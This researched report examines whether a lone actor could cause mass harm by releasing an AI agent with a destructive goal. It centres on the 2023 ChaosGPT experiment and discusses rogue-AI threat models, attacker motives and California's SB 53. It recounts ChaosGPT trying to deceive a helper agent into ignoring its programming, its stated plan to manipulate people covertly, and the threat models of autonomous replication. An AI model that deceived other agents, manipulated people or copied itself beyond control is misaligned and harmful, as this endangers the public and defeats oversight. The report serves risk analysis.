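# Could one person cause a catastrophe by releasing an AI agent with a destructive goal?

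## The scenario and the ChaosGPT experiment of 2023

Researchers who study AI misuse consider a scenario in which one person or a few people, without the backing of a state, release an AI agent with a destructive goal. They take a highly capable AI system with weak or missing protections against harmful use, instruct it to harm people on a large scale, and leave it running with little or no further direction. The system chooses the steps, carries them out and tries again when they fail. Researchers described this scenario in print in 2023, shortly after an anonymous programmer had publicly tried a crude version called ChaosGPT. It managed only some web searches and a few posts on Twitter. ChaosGPT is simple enough that every part of it is visible, which makes it a good example for learning the vocabulary of the subject.

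### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the likely continuation is an answer, which is roughly how a chatbot such as ChatGPT works. On its own, the model only produces text. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, describes such models as typically confined to isolated exchanges and contrasts them with agents, which act over time and interact with outside systems.

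A language model can be made into an AI agent without changing the model itself. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it chooses and carries out successive actions towards a goal. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web search, a place to store files or a way to run code, and the model uses them by writing commands in its output. The software around the model, called the scaffold, reads and runs each command, adds the result to the model's input along with notes on what has happened so far, and prompts the model for the next command.

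Auto-GPT was one of the first scaffolds to reach a wide public. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released it on 30 March 2023 as free software built on the GPT models of the company OpenAI. Its intended use was commercial: the documentation of Auto-GPT describes a program that runs businesses "to increase net worth". A user typed in a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals, and then a loop began:

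1. The scaffold sends the model the goals and whatever it has stored in memory.
2. The model writes a few lines of "thoughts", its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of that plan, and a command.
3. The scaffold runs the command, for instance a web search.
4. The result goes into memory and the scaffold returns to the first step, so that the next plan can take the result into account.

By default, Auto-GPT paused after each action until the user approved the next one. A setting called continuous mode removed the pause, and the documentation warned that it was "potentially dangerous" and might lead the program to "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". This setting turns Auto-GPT from a supervised assistant into a released agent, which someone starts and then leaves to act. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, from April 2023, explained to lay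 readers that a chatbot needs a new prompt for every response, whereas the user of Auto-GPT supplies one high-level goal and the model makes and executes the plan.

In practice the plans were poor. According to the newsletter, such agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes. Users often found them stuck in loops, attempting a subtask they had already finished. Running them also cost money because each step required a paid call to a model on OpenAI's computers. A full day of developing the program could cost as much as $20, according to Richards's documentation.

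Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful use. Some are built into the model, because its developer has trained it to decline certain requests. Others are applied by the company that provides the model, which can filter what goes in and out or close a customer's account. Someone who runs a copy of the model on their own computer can leave out these external safeguards.

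### What ChaosGPT did

On 5 April 2023, six days after Auto-GPT came out, a YouTube channel named ChaosGPT posted a video called "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT* records more than 119,000 views in the first week. The programmer had modified Auto-GPT, switched on continuous mode and typed in a role. The role was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

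Inquirer's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) lists the five goals as destroying humanity, dominating the world, causing chaos for its own sake, controlling people through manipulation, and attaining immortality. Each goal came with a line of explanation. For the third, it was that the AI "finds pleasure in creating chaos and destruction"; for the fifth, that it seeks its own continued existence and replication. These lines were part of the input rather than something the model came up with. Auto-GPT takes its goals from the user, and according to The Decoder, the program acted on its own only after it had received a name, a character and goals.

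The video runs to about 25 minutes, and Futurism transcribed the first pass through the loop. Under "thoughts", the program printed that it needed to "find the most destructive weapons available to humans". The plan had three steps: search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results, and design strategies for working these weapons into its long-term planning. All the difficulty lies in the third step. Under "criticism", the program printed that it would need the help of other GPT agents.

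The scaffold ran the search. From a news article, the model picked out the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and then proposed tweeting about it to attract followers who shared the interest. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that later in the video, ChaosGPT started a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, to do more research on deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then produced a plan to deceive the second agent and instructed it to ignore its programming. The second agent still declined, and ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself.

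At this stage, ChaosGPT's only output to reach the outside world was two Twitter posts, made a quarter of an hour apart. One called the Tsar Bomba the most powerful nuclear device ever created and asked what would happen "if I got my hands on one". The other described human beings as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and announced a commitment to eliminating them. When Vice looked, the account had 19 followers. The audience grew after the press took notice, and Know Your Meme shows the posts with about 34,000 and 112,000 views. Those view counts are very weak evidence that an agent can persuade people, because the viewers came to see posts they had already read about.

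A second video followed within a week. Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* reports that the program now ranked its goals by how achievable they were and put manipulation first, because destroying humanity "might require me to gain more power and resources". By then the account had around 2,600 followers. ChaosGPT replied to a few commenters, telling one that humanity was doomed. It also printed an intention to manipulate people while concealing its aims, then tweeted that the masses are easily swayed. Futurism pointed out that the program's creator, not the program, had presumably uploaded the video. Nobody outside the project knows how many runs the creator discarded, or how much of the account's later activity a person chose.

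### Which model it was, and whether its safeguards held

Sources disagree about which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder says it ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official programming interface. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, places the experiment one month after the release of GPT-4 and implies that GPT-4 was the model. According to Know Your Meme, the video's description mentions the official OpenAI interface but doesn't name the model.

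Auto-GPT's documentation shows how both versions could have arisen. The standard set-up used GPT-4 to generate text and GPT-3.5 to summarise files, but people without access to GPT-4 could run the whole program on GPT-3.5. Vice's remark that the helper ran on GPT-3.5 is a hint that the main model was something else, but it does not settle the question. Either way, the model was a commercial one on OpenAI's computers, reached through a customer account that OpenAI could have closed.

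The other disagreement, over whether the project bypassed the model's safety measures, matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it "bypassed the AI's safety filters". *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey of safety risks, likewise says that ChaosGPT circumvented "AI's safety barriers". The detailed accounts of the video don't support this wording very well. None of them describes anyone retraining the model or attacking its filters. Someone entered a destructive role in a field meant for a business plan, and the model responded in that role. According to The Decoder, the mission was what set ChaosGPT apart from other uses of the same software.

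The video plainly shows a refusal at one point, when the helper declined a request and kept declining as ChaosGPT tried to override it. If The Decoder is right about the model, GPT-3.5 accepted the destruction of humanity as a goal in one role and refused a research task in another. That would suggest that the trained refusals of early 2023 were inconsistent, not that they had been bypassed. One could still call the fictional role a bypass, since assigning one is a known way to get past a model's trained refusals, but that is partly a question of wording.

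The main model's compliance is also weak evidence about safeguards, because it did nothing that safeguards need to stop. Anyone can search the web for the largest bomb ever tested, and many people post misanthropic remarks on Twitter. As far as the published accounts show, the program never asked a model for information that would have helped someone hurt people, so the experiment did not test whether safeguards would block such a request.

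### How researchers stated the scenario

Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss ChaosGPT under the heading "Unleashing AI Agents". They first distinguish agents from tools. People use tools such as hammers and toasters to pursue their own purposes, while an agent itself takes actions in the world to pursue an open-ended goal. Agents therefore pose a risk that ordinary tools do not: "people could build AIs that pursue dangerous goals". Malicious people could do so on purpose, and the paper gives ChaosGPT as an example.

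They call it "merely a warning", because it lacked three abilities. It could not successfully form long-term plans, it could not hack computers, and it could not survive and spread. Each of these is easy to recognise in the video. The plan for world destruction stalled after the web search. The program could browse and run code, but no account has it breaking into anything. And it existed only as long as its creator kept it running and kept paying OpenAI, with no means of copying itself anywhere else. (All this describes one program in April 2023, and the authors' worry was about its successors.)

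Their scenario is broader than the one considered here. They hold that releasing a more sophisticated ChaosGPT could bring mass destruction "even if those AIs aren't explicitly told to harm humanity", and they include people who might release an agent out of ideology or sympathy for machines. The narrower scenario, in which the agent has explicit orders to do harm, is the simplest to analyse because there is no need to settle whether a harmless-sounding goal would turn out badly.

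Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, the outcome depends on the least careful or most hostile of them, however restrained the others are. They apply this to well-meaning people too. If a research team publishes a powerful biological model because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, it has decided for everybody, including the groups that judged it too risky. The Center for AI Safety newsletter calls this the "unilateralist's curse" and applies it to ChaosGPT, warning that if someone builds AIs capable of severe harm, "it only takes one person to ask".

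Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, reached a similar conclusion through a more formal argument. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May 2023, he defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He argued that machines can in principle have human-level intelligence because brains are biological machines. A computer that could learn as well as a human would surpass humans, since it can read far more than any person and pool what many copies of it have learned. People could therefore build a superintelligent system that pursues goals autonomously, and it would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity. He concluded that once the principles are known, somebody could build a rogue system.

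Bengio grants that a rogue AI being possible does not mean one will appear, but in a section headed "Genocidal Humans" he argues for how one might. He says the fastest route is for a person with the skills and means to build one deliberately, with the destruction of humanity or part of it as its explicit goal. People who would do this are somewhat rare, and individuals at present generally lack the means to do catastrophic harm, but a publicly available recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means. Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require huge capital and expertise and destroy one city or region at a time.

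Bengio also argues that the recipe would be easy to use. These systems take goals in plain language, so almost anyone could give them a malicious one, even if the system understood it imperfectly. Auto-GPT had just shown that a model with little agency of its own could be turned into a goal-driven system. Safeguards had also proved weak. OpenAI had built ChatGPT to avoid bad behaviour, but within a few months people found ways to "jailbreak" it, or talk it out of its restrictions. Bengio expected that any hacker with a freely available model could write the standing instructions from scratch, including genocidal ones. He adds that the scenario would require a more powerful AI than existed, which was "fortunately not yet the case".

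The weakest part of this argument is its last step, that one hostile system is enough, rather than its premises about brains and machines. Bengio's rogue AI is smarter than all humans, which would go most of the way towards a catastrophe if the world had only the defences of 2023. But by the time a lone individual can get hold of such a system, companies and governments will probably have had comparable ones for some time and used them to find and repair weaknesses. A single rogue agent would then have to beat other machines as well as people. The worry remains, because attack may be much easier than defence in some fields, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think that biological weapons are one of them. Still, the argument needs to account for the strength of the defences.

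Bengio also specifies a more capable AI than the scenario requires. An agent could cause a disaster on the scale of a large terrorist attack without being superintelligent, if it were good enough at a few relevant things. Knowing whether superintelligence exists is therefore not enough to tell whether one person could cause a catastrophe this way.

### A warning or a stunt

Most journalists who watched the videos were more amused than alarmed. Vice's second article concluded that "we do not currently have much to fear". It argued that language models can write, and that ChaosGPT could tweet and run Google searches, but that it could not collect weapons and could barely manipulate anyone. The article also said that the program's pronouncements echoed science fiction and social media posts written by people. Inquirer argued that the program had no motivations or intentions and was following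 its user's commands, and that people who saw malice in it were projecting their own feelings onto a machine.

The observation that "it only follows its user's commands" is a good reply to anyone who took the video as proof that AI hates us, but it doesn't address the danger in the scenario. An agent that carried out a massacre because it was instructed to would do the same damage as an agent with a grudge, so its obedience is nearly the problem itself. Futurism's article came closer to the problem when it attributed the worry to the human motives behind the experiment rather than to anything the program had managed to do.

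A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *“GPT agents” are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?* gave ChaosGPT "effectively zero chance" of even slight success. The commenter compared its alarmed viewers to the cinema audience of 1895 that reportedly ran from a film of an approaching train, because both mistook an image of danger for real danger. The commenter added that the comparison was imperfect, because a filmed train stays harmless, while there was good reason to think the mechanism in this kind of program was "only harmless for now".

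As a demonstration of what an agent could do, ChaosGPT was a stunt, and Hendrycks and his co-authors do not really dispute this. The case for calling it a warning rests on an expectation about later models, which a 2023 video cannot confirm or refute, and on how quickly it happened. Within a week of Richards publishing a tool for running businesses, somebody had told it to destroy humanity and switched off the approval step. This shows that an agent with a destructive goal takes no special effort to set up, and that someone will try it. It shows much less about how many people would do it in earnest, because the programmer used a paid account with a large company and put the results on YouTube, which someone who meant it would be unlikely to do.

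### Three scenarios that are easy to confuse with this one

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* sorts these risks into four categories by cause: malicious use, competitive races between developers, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AIs", meaning systems that escape control because of how they work inside. An agent released with a destructive goal falls under malicious use because it is doing what someone told it to do, even though it may look rogue to everyone who encounters it.

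A person could instead use a chatbot as an adviser. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an extremist group obtains a leaked biological model, gets help designing a virus, and then makes and releases the virus itself. Here the people supply the persistence and do the physical work. The natural measure of danger is uplift, which is how much the AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. A released agent has to supply the persistence and most of the competence, and the person might contribute only the first instruction. The two cases can overlap. Someone could check on an agent once a day and help it past obstacles, and an agent could pay people to run errands whose purpose they don't know.

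A different worry is that a model will act against the wishes of its developer or user. Bengio gives the example of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus to reduce the human population, a catastrophe nobody wanted, because its instructions were not clear enough about what counts as harm. Getting a system to do what people intend is the problem of alignment. Solving it only in the narrow sense of perfect obedience would not prevent someone from releasing a destructive agent, and might make the danger worse, since the agent would obey a murderous user. Some evidence is still relevant to both problems. If a model in a laboratory test copies itself to another computer without permission, that is some evidence of what an agent could do on orders.

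In their discussion of remedies, Hendrycks and his co-authors separate individuals or small groups who cause a disaster from governments or corporations that use AI to entrench their power. The released-agent scenario involves the first kind of actor. A state can train or buy its own models, staff an operation with experts and shelter the computers on its own territory, so it hardly faces several of the obstacles that a lone individual does. It also has cities and a population that others can retaliate against. Evidence about what state hackers have done with AI is therefore a poor guide to what one person acting alone could do.

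California law draws similar distinctions. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, puts duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and its definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of incident. According to the text archived in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the first is expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight" that is a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder or extortion if a human had done it. The third is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The adviser fits the first kind and the disobedient model fits the third. The released agent fits the second most closely, although that category also includes conduct nobody ordered.

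### How much harm counts

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a material and foreseeable risk that a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures "more than 50 people" or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. A California State Assembly committee analysis gives the same figures. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, and property includes intangible property, so an attack on computer systems could exceed the $1 billion threshold without physically hurting anyone.

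Large-scale harm, the lower of the two levels of catastrophe considered here, means roughly what SB 53 describes: one incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which limits it to the largest developers. This report drops that restriction because an attacker could use a model below the threshold. The legislature's own findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The report keeps the law's exclusion of risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. This exclusion is close to the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

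The higher level is a global catastrophe, an event that kills millions of people or more. The two levels are far apart, but arguments in this field often blur them. In 1995, five members of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, according to Hendrycks and his co-authors. That passes the lower threshold many times over, but it would take tens of thousands of equally deadly attacks to kill a million people. The COVID-19 pandemic did kill millions. Evidence that a released agent could do as much harm as Aum did is often not evidence that it could do as much as a pandemic.

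### The six conditions

For a released agent to cause harm at either level, six things have to be true in the same case.

1. Someone wants it. There has to be a person or a small group who seriously intends mass harm and settles on an AI agent as the means.
2. They obtain a capable model with weak safeguards. It might be an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, or it might be a company's model whose protections they have got around.
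3. The agent takes up the goal and pursues it. It must not refuse at the outset, and it must not wander off or get stuck over what may be many thousands of steps.
4. It stays running. Somebody or something has to keep supplying computers and money, perhaps after the authorities have begun to look for it. Autonomous replication, in which an agent obtains computing resources and runs further copies of itself without human help, is one way this could happen.
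5. It has a route to large-scale harm. There must be something within the agent's reach, through computer networks or through people and materials in the physical world, that would in fact cross one of the two thresholds.
6. Defences fail. The people whose job is to detect, block or contain such an attack, and the AI systems they use for it, do not do so in time.

In the ChaosGPT experiment, a user typed in a destructive goal and the model went along with it, but the agent had nothing that would have helped it cause harm, and it never tested any defence.

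The chance that all six conditions hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Multiplying six fractions tends to give a small number, but two things raise the overall risk. First, the conditions are not independent. An agent that is good at breaking into computers has a possible route to harm and also computers to run on, so one advance in ability can help meet both conditions. Second, the product is the chance for a single attempt, and the number of people who might make one is not fixed.

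## Who would give an agent a destructive goal

Very few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, and fewer still want to end humanity. Scholars who study these people mostly agree that they exist but disagree about how much that matters. In the past it mattered little, because someone who wanted everyone dead could not kill everyone alone. An AI agent that did most of the work would change this, at least in principle, so the risk depends a good deal on who these people have been and what held them back.

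### The doomsday button

In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) complained that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but had hardly looked at the people who might use them. To find such people, Torres asked who would deliberately press a "doomsday button" if everyone on Earth had access to one. A person who chose extinction would need to be both suicidal, in the sense of not caring about their own survival, and omnicidal, meaning that they want everyone else to die. Very few states or political terrorists meet both conditions. Torres's examples are North Korea and al-Qaeda, which want to change the world and therefore need it to survive.

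Torres then sorts the remaining candidates. Apart from hostile states and superintelligent machines, which are not small actors, they are religious terrorists, ecoterrorists and "idiosyncratic actors", people with private reasons for hating the world. Torres worries most about the idiosyncratic actors because there are probably more of them. The main example is the two students who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. They were murderous and suicidal, and Torres thinks it plausible that they would have pressed the button. That is a guess, but their actual plan shows that two people with no organisation behind them intended harm well above this report's lower threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. They killed 13 people, and all 488 students in the cafeteria could have died if their bombs had gone off.

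Wanting to kill all of humanity is much rarer. Torres found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everybody else. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves, expecting to board an alien spacecraft, but they did not attack anyone else. Apocalyptic sects that wanted to destroy the world generally expected their own members to survive. Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent bombs by post as the "Unabomber", wanted to end industrial civilisation, and any deaths this caused were not the goal.

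These distinctions matter less for a released agent than for extinction. A later chapter on the same subject, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts people by whether they aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off a global war, or cause extinction. Someone could give an agent any of these goals. Someone with none of these four aims, who only wants to kill everyone in one city and get away with it, could still cause a disaster.

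The button test also leaves out effort. Pressing a button takes none, whereas every real attack has taken planning, secrecy and usually some physical courage. Many people who would never spend a year building such a button might press one at a bad moment.

In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue that, among roughly eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or some private belief system. They also see a "silver lining": an individual would find it much harder than a group to cause harm on that scale, and a group needs a shared reason. Family loyalty or thrill-seeking might draw someone into an ordinary terrorist cell, but would seldom bring anyone to accept the end of the world. The shared reason would therefore usually have to be an ideology, and few ideologies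 support exterminating humanity.

Kallenborn and Ackerman name three beliefs that could lead someone to want to destroy humanity or civilisation. Cathartic utopians believe that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Extreme environmentalists think that the rest of nature would be better off without people, or without civilisation. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small enlightened cadre. The third belief is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most, which could imply that painlessly ending all human life would be a kindness. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted this view.

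Most terrorists are far from wanting destruction on this scale. They have constituencies and things they want to achieve, as Kallenborn explained in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023). Kallenborn and a fellow researcher conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. They base this more on terrorists' capabilities than on their motives, and they list AI among the technologies that could lower the barriers to causing such harm.

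### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented case of a group that wanted to bring on the end of the world is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Philipp Bleek traces how the cult came to want this. It started as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that it was inevitable and only the cult would survive it, and later that the cult should hasten it. The turning point seems to have been Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, on which Aum spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

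By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. It spent millions on unconventional weapons. Some of its projects were far-fetched, including a search for earthquake machines, and it bought land in Australia in the hope of mining uranium for a bomb. Its biological programme was more serious. The man in charge had done doctoral work in virology, and the cult carried out several attacks with what the programme produced, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult also developed chemical weapons, which it eventually used instead, and those attacks killed people.

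According to Bleek, Aum's biological weapons efforts failed partly because the work was hard and partly because the cult was impatient and careless, and a later group might be less so. Aum also kept trying for several years despite repeated failures.

On the first condition, Aum shows that a group with money and trained people can sincerely want a catastrophe for years. But it was not a small actor in the sense used here. Asahara needed thousands of followers to pay for the work and staff the buildings, many of whom probably didn't know what they were working on, and about a dozen people in the inner circle to commit the crimes. Bleek thinks the earlier killings helped hold that circle together, because members who had taken part could hardly leave. All this took years and made the group visible. An obedient and competent agent could give someone like Asahara the labour without the followers,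 which would make Kallenborn and Ackerman's silver lining much less reassuring.

### Two attackers who consulted a chatbot

In 2025, American officials described two bombings in which the attacker had asked an AI chatbot questions. In both cases the AI gave advice, and a person did everything else.

On 1 January a serving soldier in the US Army, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Las Vegas police said that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack and had asked it about explosives. OpenAI said that its model had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful use. In his notes, Livelsberger called the explosion a wake-up call to Americans rather than a terrorist attack, and wrote about comrades he had lost and lives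 he had taken. Nothing in this suggests that he wanted to kill large numbers of people. The case is evidence that attackers will use chatbots as readily as other people do, but we can learn little from it about who would release an agent with a destructive goal.

The Palm Springs case is more relevant to the question. On 17 May, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and destroying the building. Long Beach Post reports that four bystanders went to hospital and later went home. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an affidavit attributes the attack to his belief that people should not be born without their consent and that "non-existence is best". These views are called anti-natalism and pro-mortalism.

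Prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, with supplying materials for the bomb. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) says the two met in online anti-natalist forums and bonded over a "shared belief that people shouldn't exist". Park died in federal custody within weeks of the charge, according to Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*, so no court tested the allegations.

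Prosecutors said little about AI. They said records from a chat application show that Bartkus researched explosives there three days before Park came to stay with him, more than three months before the attack. It is unknown whether the answers helped him, or whether he could have found the same information with a search engine. If the charges were right, Park contributed far more than the chatbot did.

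Bartkus is closer than anyone in the earlier literature to the type that Kallenborn and Ackerman had described as purely theoretical. His reported reasoning pointed to a conclusion similar to that of negative utilitarianism, though it differed in relying on consent as well as on the value of existing. He was willing to die, and he seems to have believed that nobody should exist. He is at least a candidate on Torres's two traits. Yet he attacked a single building, which prosecutors believe he chose because of what it stood for. Thinking that non-existence is best is far from trying to impose it on eight billion people, and the published evidence doesn't establish that he wanted to go that far. Still, by 2025 there had been a man who held something like this philosophy, was ready to kill and habitually asked an AI for help.

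### Motives for releasing an agent

The motives for releasing a destructive AI agent may differ from those for bombing a clinic. Hendrycks and colleagues give the fullest list of motives for releasing one, which can be reduced to four: malice, grievance, a belief that AI should succeed humanity, and sympathy for AI systems.

Under malice, they write that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3 per cent of the population, as an example of "sizable groups" who may want to unleash AIs to cause harm. That figure greatly overstates how many of them would want to. The labels describe people with little empathy or remorse, and those traits don't imply a wish to kill strangers. Many such people are self-interested, and a person who lives by exploiting others has good reason to keep society going. Three per cent of eight billion is 240 million people. If only one in a hundred of them attempted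 a mass killing at some time in a 70-year life, there would be about ninety attempts every day, far more than actually occur. The group that matters is some tiny and unmeasured part of the 3 per cent, along with people outside it who are ideologues, deluded or in despair.

Grievance is a better-documented cause of violence. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that some people who lose their livelihoods to automation will want to retaliate, and they point out that people with no history of violence have suddenly gone on shooting sprees. But grievances are usually against particular people or institutions. Torres describes Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who in 2004, after years of zoning disputes with his town, armoured a bulldozer and knocked down several local buildings. He was the only person who died. Someone ruined by automation seems more likely to attack an employer or an AI company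 than humanity. An agent sent against one large company might still cause more than $1 billion in damage, so grievance is a much more plausible motive for an attack that meets the lower threshold than for one that meets the higher.

Belief in AI succession is a stranger case. The paper quotes several prominent people, including Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, who has argued that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. It also reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called it "speciesist" for humans to insist on staying in control. The quoted remarks are opinions about whether AI will take over from humans and whether that would be bad, and none of them recommends killing anyone. Someone who acted on them would presumably want to free an AI to pursue its own ends, and would have no obvious reason to give it a destructive goal.

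Sympathy for AIs, like belief in succession, is a weak reason to give an agent a destructive goal. Hendrycks and his colleagues predict that people will grow attached to AI companions and that some will demand rights or autonomy for them. Such a person might well release an agent, but would have little reason to give it a destructive goal. Both motives therefore support the broader scenario in that paper, in which a released AI does harm that nobody ordered. They could matter here indirectly, if sympathisers sheltered an agent that somebody else had released with worse intentions.

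The list leaves out people who give an agent a destructive goal without meaning it, which may be what happened with ChaosGPT. A prankster wants to see what the program will do, or wants an audience. The instruction is the same whether or not the person typing it is joking. With a weak agent this hardly matters, but with a strong one the joke could do as much damage as a sincere attempt. Torres argued more generally that many more people could cause a disaster by accident than would do so on purpose. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) gives the example of 500 people with doomsday buttons, each with a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing theirs by mistake, which makes disaster almost certain within ten years.

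Pranksters pose less risk than people who sincerely want the agent to succeed. They tend to watch what the agent does, since that is why they released it, and they can stop it when it no longer amuses them. Few would bother to remove a model's safeguards or set the agent up to survive a shutdown. Capable experimenters are more worrying. They have skills that most pranksters lack, they remove the safeguards as a technical exercise, and they could be wrong to feel confident that they can contain the agent.

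### The vulnerable world argument

Nobody has counted the people who would seriously give an AI agent a destructive goal, and perhaps nobody can. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that under some conditions the number hardly matters, as long as it isn't zero. Nuclear bombs happen to need materials that are very hard to produce, but he imagines that physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with household objects. He thinks many cities would be destroyed by "nihilists, extortionists, revanchists", and by people who merely wanted to see what would happen. A government could respond only with extraordinary surveillance, or by trying to confiscate things like glass and batteries.

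His general argument can be set out in four premises:

1. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce something that makes mass destruction easy.
2. States cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop nearly all individuals and small groups from using it.
3. Human motives vary so much that in any large population a few people would use it, even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
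4. Enough of these people would also be among those with access to the technology.

If all four hold, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world changes how it polices or governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, far above the threshold of millions this report uses for a global catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

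The premise that some people would want to cause mass destruction is hard to deny, since Aum, RISE and the Columbine attackers all did. Bostrom adds that the number of such people could grow, because once one such attack has taken place, everyone knows that it is possible and the idea spreads.

The premises about technology are much less secure for AI agents. Bostrom's comparisons show that both the ease of an attack and the harm it does matter. He imagines a bulky nuclear device that five semi-skilled people could build in a year, and judges that this might not devastate civilisation, since most cities would probably escape. He then imagines a biological weapon that takes the same effort but could kill billions from a single release, so one successful group would be enough. If a released agent could at worst do what Aum did in Tokyo, civilisation would survive even a fair number of releases,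 though they would be dreadful. People with the rarest motives would determine the outcome only if a single agent could start something that spreads or cascades.

His fourth premise also rests on an unstated empirical question, which is how often one person has both the wish to cause destruction and the means. Historically this has been rare, since the people who most wanted to destroy things mostly lacked the skill, and most skilled people had other plans for their lives. An agent that supplied the skill would give more people both, without making anyone more malicious.

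### Why attackers keep to guns and bombs

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that would-be attackers ignore most of the technologies already available to them. Guns and a few kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Terrorists choose them because they are cheap, dependable and frightening. Trying something new is risky for a group that is short of money and in hiding. A weapon that fails wastes resources and embarrasses the group, and testing it gives the police more chances to notice.

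Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They think it will matter most for propaganda, recruitment, fraud and routine planning, and will make less capable attackers modestly more competent. Many attacks fail because the attacker is inexperienced or panics, and better information does not fix that. The cases so far fit their account. Besides the two American ones, they cite Indian investigators who say that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives. In all three cases, the attackers used AI to help them with conventional weapons.

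Past forecasts also give this scepticism some support. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other groups had spoken of launching a cyberattack on the United States. Investigators have still not confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to any terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers have killed many people with knives and vehicles.

Some of the reasons for preferring familiar weapons don't apply to an agent that needs little skill to use. Fear of failure mostly affects organisations. A lone person with no network to expose and no supporters to disappoint loses little when an agent gets stuck, and can start it again the next day. Agents are also becoming familiar as ordinary office software, and Byman and Subrahmanian observe that terrorists adopt tools once these are on general sale and widely used, as the Islamic State did with social media. Someone who still preferred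 cheap, readily available tools could therefore end up using an agent.

Reliability is still a strong reason to choose a conventional weapon over an agent. Someone who wants to kill people soon knows what a gun does, but nobody has yet seen a released agent kill anyone on purpose. Some attackers also want to be present at the attack or to die in it, and releasing an agent involves neither. These people would probably use an agent only as an assistant unless someone else's success with one made it look dependable.

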